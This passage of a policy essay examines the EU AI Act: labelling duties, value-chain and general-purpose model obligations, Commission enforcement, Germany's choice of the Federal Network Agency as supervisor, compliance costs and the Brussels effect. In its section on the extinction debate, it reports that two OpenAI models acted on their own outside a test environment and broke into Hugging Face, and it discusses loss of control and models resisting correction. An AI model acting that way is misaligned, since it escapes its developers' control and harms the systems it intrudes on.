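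A professional user must label a deepfake in a way that people can see or hear, even if the provider has already added a machine-readable mark. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media has no such duty unless they regularly earn money from it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Criminals will not label a cloned voice anyway. Text needs a label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and even then it is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, according to the European Commission's *Article 50*.

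Article 50 does not require a search engine to show which sentences it found and which a model composed. Companies can follow a voluntary code on marking and labelling, which came out on 10 June 2026 according to DLA Piper (2026).

**The value chain.** Article 25 partly addresses the complaint that responsibility is scattered. If Mr Schmidt's bank turns a general chatbot into a tool for assessing loan applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended wording in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing.

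The original provider can avoid this by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank would then bear the duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including general-purpose models. The article does not specify who is responsible for errors made by an AI tool outside the high-risk class, such as one that summarises news.

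**General-purpose models.** Simon and colleagues ask for high standards of transparency and quality for the underlying models, and the Act contains such standards. Under *Article 53* of the Act, providers must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Providers of open models are exempt from this and from the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The technical documentation must cover the main design choices and methods for detecting bias, but it goes to the AI Office on request and not to the public, so the value judgements mostly remain hidden.

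A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a model provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. An adaptation that uses less can introduce a serious bias without triggering any of the duties of a model provider.

The strictest duties depend on systemic risk. The definition, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers serious effects on health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread along the value chain. This spread of harm from one model to many products is close to what Simon and colleagues call monoculture.

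But the Act sets its threshold for this risk in computing operations, which measure computing effort rather than danger. According to the German Informatics Society's *AI Section (FBKI) publishes statement on generative AI and the AI Act*, its chair Ralf Möller considers it neither sensible nor generally possible to base regulation on a system's architecture or to limit its performance. He wants regulators to examine the social context in which people use the system.

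Nobody can examine every context in which a model is used when thousands of companies build on it, but a provider can calculate computing power before training ends. The European Commission's *Article 51* also allows the Commission to classify models below the threshold as equally risky, for instance because of their abilities or number of users.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out concrete steps for meeting these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

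The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* lists the next steps, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine providers.

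Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. These powers did not exist in practice when Simon and colleagues wrote, and they make it hard to maintain the criticism that the law ignores the underlying models.

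It is less certain whether the Commission can verify what providers tell it. In an open letter of November 2026, summarised by Uuk, several organisations and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check figures on computing power and test results. Spiecker and Towfigh had criticised the self-checks for high-risk systems for much the same reason. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

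### The dispute over extinction

Simon and colleagues warn that "pseudo debates" about the end of humanity through AI, the disappearance of work and conscious chatbots can distract readers from real and urgent risks. Their reason is that present systems only recombine patterns and have neither understanding nor consciousness.

That is a reason to doubt that a chatbot has feelings, but a weak reason to dismiss the danger. A program that breaks into computers can do damage whether or not it understands anything. The AI Act, which the EU had adopted a few months before the paper, already reflected this view. Its recitals list models that copy themselves or do not follow human intentions as possible systemic risks. Under the Code of Practice, providers of the most powerful models must always examine four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological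 and nuclear weapons.

According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models, acting on their own and outside the test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories of the open letter, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, cited such incidents and the models' new ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. They called for full enforcement of the rules on systemic risk, including fines and withdrawal from the market if necessary.

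The main argument for taking extinction seriously is that nobody could undo it. If a system more capable than people pursued an unintended goal and resisted correction, people might not get a second chance. On this view, a regulator that waits for proof will act too late. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war.

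Critics reply that attention is limited and that nobody can calculate the probability of such an event. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others argued in 2023 that talk of all-powerful future machines distracts from exploited workers, stolen data and the growing power of a few companies. Governments disagree too. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", while the EU supports an international body to monitor AI safety.

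The Hugging Face attack shows that developers can lose control of their systems, though not that AI will wipe out humanity. "Pseudo debate" is therefore a poor description of at least the part of the argument about loss of control. The phrase dates from 2024, so it is not evidence of what Spiecker or her co-authors think of the events of 2026.

Their worry about distraction still has some basis in the Code of Practice. Discrimination is not one of the four dangers that providers must always examine. A provider has to consider risks to fundamental rights, but it may conclude that they are not systemic and stop there.

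## Supervision, enforcement and the cost of regulation

When Voelkel interviewed Spiecker, Germany did not yet have a supervisor for the AI Act. Spiecker criticised the lack of transparency, the missing content standards and the weak monitoring. Monitoring matters because individuals cannot check compliance themselves.

Spiecker does not explain there what she means by content standards, but Article 15 shows the likely problem. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Suppose an inspector finds that a recruitment program wrongly rejects 12 percent of qualified women and 9 percent of qualified men. The inspector can check whether the provider measured and documented this, but it is much harder to say whether a gap of three percentage points breaks the law. Technical standards are supposed to provide such benchmarks, but they were still missing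 when the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

Germany proved her right about monitoring for a while. The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, and member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, a deadline Germany missed by almost a year. In March 2026, Sombetzki (2026) told the German parliament in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, a statement for the NGO AlgorithmWatch, that the bans could not be effectively enforced because, for example, there was no authority to receive complaints.

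### Her argument for a data protection supervisor

When Spiecker gave the interview, the government seemed likely to choose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy and other network markets. The federal data protection commissioner was also under discussion. Spiecker's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The choice of authority affects what the regulation will look like in practice.
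2. The Federal Network Agency's core task is competition in network markets, whereas the commissioner's is data protection.
3. AI is less like a network than like a technology that calls human autonomy, freedom and possibly democracy into question.
4. AI is therefore a matter of data protection.

The first two steps are in Voelkel's words and the last two in Spiecker's. She does not explicitly say that the commissioner should get the job, but the argument clearly supports that conclusion.

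The third step is convincing for facial recognition or a program that ranks job applicants, but less so for AI that controls a water pump, which the Act also covers. The conclusion also depends on data protection law being the right tool against threats to autonomy. Often it is, because a program usually needs data about people to judge or influence them. But a chatbot can manipulate users without having any data about them. Spiecker and Towfigh themselves preferred the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency as supervisor for bias in software, which data protection authorities have no power to investigate.

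The description of the Federal Network Agency is also incomplete. The agency has long inspected radio equipment, which is product regulation, and since 2024 it has coordinated the supervision of online platforms in Germany.

Spiecker adds the practical test of whether the state can ensure, with its available resources, that the rules are implemented. This fits her earlier work, in which she and Towfigh argued that self-regulation depends on the law behind it. But the test does not clearly favour data protection authorities. In Germany the federal commissioner mainly supervises federal bodies, and the authorities of the sixteen states supervise most private companies. The government would have had to give the commissioner new powers over companies or accept up to sixteen interpretations of the AI Act.

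### What Germany decided

The digital ministry (BMDS) presented its draft, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), on 11 September 2025. The cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026, and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, held a hearing on 23 March. Ten experts took part, including the heads of the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) and the data protection authority, but not Spiecker. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, let it through in July after an attempt to call the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The law has been in force since 29 July 2026, and the Federal Network Agency is now the main market surveillance authority and the central point for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

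The government gave its reasons in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It wanted to use existing authorities where a sector already had one and to put everything else in one place. It rejected the data protection commissioner even for the most sensitive state uses of AI, for these reasons:

- Splitting responsibilities would leave companies and public bodies unsure whom to ask.
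- Data protection authorities focus primarily on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, so they might interpret the Act differently.
- AI specialists are scarce, and several authorities would compete for them.

The first reason also has support outside the government. At a Science Media Center briefing, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker approved of the attempt to give companies a one-stop shop. The digital industry association Bitkom, in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), welcomed the legal certainty and the agency's central role. Sombetzki, who opposed other parts of the bill, also liked the single point of contact.

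The result is only partly a one-stop shop. The table below combines the law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), with the usual responsibilities under data protection law.

| AI in use | Supervisor under the AI Act | Supervisor under data protection law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private employer's recruitment program | Federal Network Agency | State data protection authority |
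| Bank's credit-scoring program | BaFin, the federal financial regulator | State data protection authority |
| Facial recognition by the federal police | Independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency | Federal data protection commissioner |
| City administration's program | Authority under state law | State data protection authority |
| General-purpose AI model | The Commission's AI Office | Authority where the provider has its main EU establishment |

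Since the Omnibus, the AI Office in Brussels can also be responsible for supervising a recruitment tool if the tool's provider makes the underlying model, while the Federal Network Agency supervises a competitor's tool built on the same model.

### What the data protection authorities wanted

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner, at first shared Spiecker's conclusion. In heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner wants to focus on AI, security and health*, she said she was firmly convinced that AI supervision belonged with the federal and state data protection authorities. She cited their expertise and independence, and the comparatively low cost.

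According to a press release from the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2025), neither the Federal Network Agency nor the state data protection authorities needed all the supervisory powers, and Germany should follow the balance in the AI Act itself. Article 74(8) requires member states to choose either the data protection authorities or another equally independent body to supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and elections. The Datenschutzkonferenz (2025), the joint body of the German data protection authorities, objected that the September draft ignored the first option. Its members already supervise the same systems under data protection law, so a second supervisor would add the bureaucracy the government wanted to avoid.

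This middle position follows better from Spiecker's premises than her own conclusion does, because the listed uses are those in which AI most clearly threatens freedom and democracy. Product inspectors can continue to supervise lifts and radio equipment.

By the time of the hearing, the commissioner was mainly asking for binding cooperation. In her *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), she called the government's remark about her field a problematic generalisation and said that protecting fundamental rights is an integral part of AI regulation. She cited a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that requires other authorities to coordinate with the data protection authorities when they have to assess data protection law. She proposed that data protection authorities write binding guidelines for market surveillance and that inspectors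 be required to consult those authorities in complex cases.

An inspector at the Federal Network Agency could tell a software company to find out whether its recruitment program disadvantages migrants. The company would need data on ethnic origin, which it may use only if this is strictly necessary. The inspector might think it is, while the state data protection authority disagrees. The commissioner wanted the law to state that data protection authorities interpret this rule. The Greens proposed the same, but the committee rejected their motion, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The law now only requires market surveillance authorities to involve the data protection authorities where a matter affects their remit.

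### Is the new chamber independent?

For the sensitive uses in Article 74(8), Germany created a chamber inside the Federal Network Agency, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. By law, the chamber acts completely independently and accepts no instructions.

Sombetzki objects that the law does not explain how this independence will work. The federal government makes the final decision on who becomes president or vice-president of the agency, whereas the Bundestag elects the data protection commissioner, who has her own budget. Sombetzki also doubts that all three members have the necessary expertise, since one vice-president is responsible only for energy. The party Die Linke argued in committee that a chamber made up of the agency's leadership probably does not meet the Act's requirements.

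This objection is serious because the digital ministry supervises part of the agency's other work, so the same three people must be independent of a ministry they answer to in their other role. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that Austria's data protection commission was not independent enough, partly because its managing member was also an official supervised by the Federal Chancellery. The German chamber's members differ in that they head their own agency, but their two roles create a similar problem.

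The chamber's powers over the state are also limited. No authority, including the chamber, can fine public bodies under the law, though the chamber can order corrections. It does not review whether the police were right to use facial recognition in a particular case. If the Federal Network Agency wants to act against a federal tax authority's AI system, it also needs the finance ministry's consent, and if the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the supervision. Spiecker's doubts about monitoring apply more to public bodies than to private companies.

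### Complaints, staff and fines

The law lets individuals who cannot check compliance themselves send any complaint about the AI Act to the Federal Network Agency, which must pass it on to the right authority. The Bundestag committee stated that supervision includes the right to an explanation of an individual decision. Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer who refuses to give a rejected applicant this explanation risks a fine of up to €50,000. That is a small sum for a large company, and none of it goes to the applicant. The Greens also wanted binding deadlines for handling complaints but did not get them.

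It is hard to judge whether the agency has enough staff, since nobody yet knows how many high-risk systems the authorities will have to supervise. The German government planned 43 new posts at the agency, about 33 of them for specialist work, including inspections, complaints, advice to companies and support for other authorities. It estimated the extra cost for all German authorities at €49 million a year, two thirds of it for the states and municipalities. The far-right AfD called this bloated and counted six federal and sixteen state authorities. The Greens said resources were lacking.

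Some evidence supports Spiecker's view that an authority's other tasks affect how it regulates. The German law makes the Federal Network Agency responsible for promoting innovation as well as for inspections. The agency must run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under its guidance, and advise small firms. The Bundestag also asked it to develop indicators for the quality of its advice, but not for its enforcement. An agency that judges itself by how satisfied companies are may hesitate to punish them. But good advice can also prevent breaches that a small inspectorate would never discover.

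The government must evaluate the new structure within eighteen months, by late January 2028. By then the postponed high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and credit will have applied for only about eight weeks. A second evaluation is due by July 2029.

### Do strict rules drive companies away?

Critics say heavy regulation makes companies move elsewhere and slows innovation. Spiecker answers with an example from environmental law. Germany adopted relatively strict rules early, and German companies developed filters to comply with them. When smog became a problem in China's fast-growing cities, China looked for a solution on the world market and found German technology.

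Economists call this idea the Porter hypothesis, after Michael Porter. In 1995 he and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can make companies more innovative and even more competitive. Later research fairly often found that such rules lead to new technology in the regulated field. The evidence that companies also become more profitable is mixed, and one successful export, chosen in hindsight, is not enough to settle the question.

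The comparison also depends on measurable standards, which Spiecker finds missing in the AI Act. An emission limit is a number, so an engineer knows when a filter is good enough and a foreign buyer can compare products. A company that wants to sell software for detecting bias has no such target until someone defines how much bias is too much. Without usable standards, the rules mainly create work for lawyers, but if the EU produces them, European companies might sell testing tools abroad.

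Moving to California would not free a company from the AI Act if it still wanted European customers, because the Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. Companies are more likely to release products later in Europe, or not at all, than to leave. In July 2024, for instance, Meta announced that it would withhold from the EU a model that processes images as well as text, because it considered the regulatory environment unpredictable. The Act also cannot explain why Europe fell behind in the first place, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost two years before the Act entered into force.

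Compliance costs are still largely estimates. In 2021 the Commission expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. For a company with fifty products, that is roughly €4,000 to €7,000 per product, but a start-up with one product has to recover the full amount from that product. Both estimates are based on the draft. Nobody can measure the full cost of complying with the final version yet, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

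More recent evidence consists largely of complaints and forecasts. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years, an outcome in which they had an obvious interest. The Commission claimed that its whole package of digital simplifications, including the AI amendments, would save up to €5 billion by 2029. The German bill put the cost to business at zero, but only because the obligations come from the EU regulation rather than the German law.

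Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) said that the German law would decide whether the Act became an innovation project or a bureaucracy project, and pointed to the many authorities that overlap across sectors and levels of government. Business and Spiecker want something similar here, since clear standards and a competent supervisor would also make compliance cheaper.

The best data come from the GDPR, and they are less favourable to her argument. Rebecca Janßen and other economists found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on data they should never have collected, and the study does not measure what users gained in privacy. Still, it is evidence that a law of this kind can reduce the number of new products, an effect the filter example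 leaves out.

### The Brussels effect and Brazil

Spiecker also replies that European law often becomes an export success. She told Voelkel that the AI Act "could also have a so-called 'Brussels effect'", meaning that other countries adopt EU rules because the EU market is so large. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term, distinguishes two ways this happens. Companies may follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, or foreign legislators may copy the rules.

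The first way is uncertain for AI because a provider can often switch off a feature for European users or offer them a different model, as Meta's decision shows. Bradford also considers the capacity to enforce rules a condition of the Brussels effect. If companies do not expect inspections in Europe, they have little reason to adopt European rules elsewhere, so the effect depends on the supervision that Spiecker finds lacking.

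There is better evidence of foreign legislators learning from the EU. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, has special duties for "high-impact" AI that resemble the EU's high-risk rules. Voelkel cites Brazil, where experts studied the European law closely for their own bill. Brazil had already modelled its 2018 data protection law largely on the GDPR.

The Brazilian Senate passed the AI bill in December 2024. Like the AI Act, it sorts systems by risk and bans some uses. But it gives people affected by high-risk systems more rights, including the right to contest a decision and ask for human review, and it makes the national data protection authority the coordinator of supervision. Spiecker's argument favours this kind of supervisor, which Germany rejected. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025, so European rules had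 influenced a Brazilian draft but not yet a Brazilian law.
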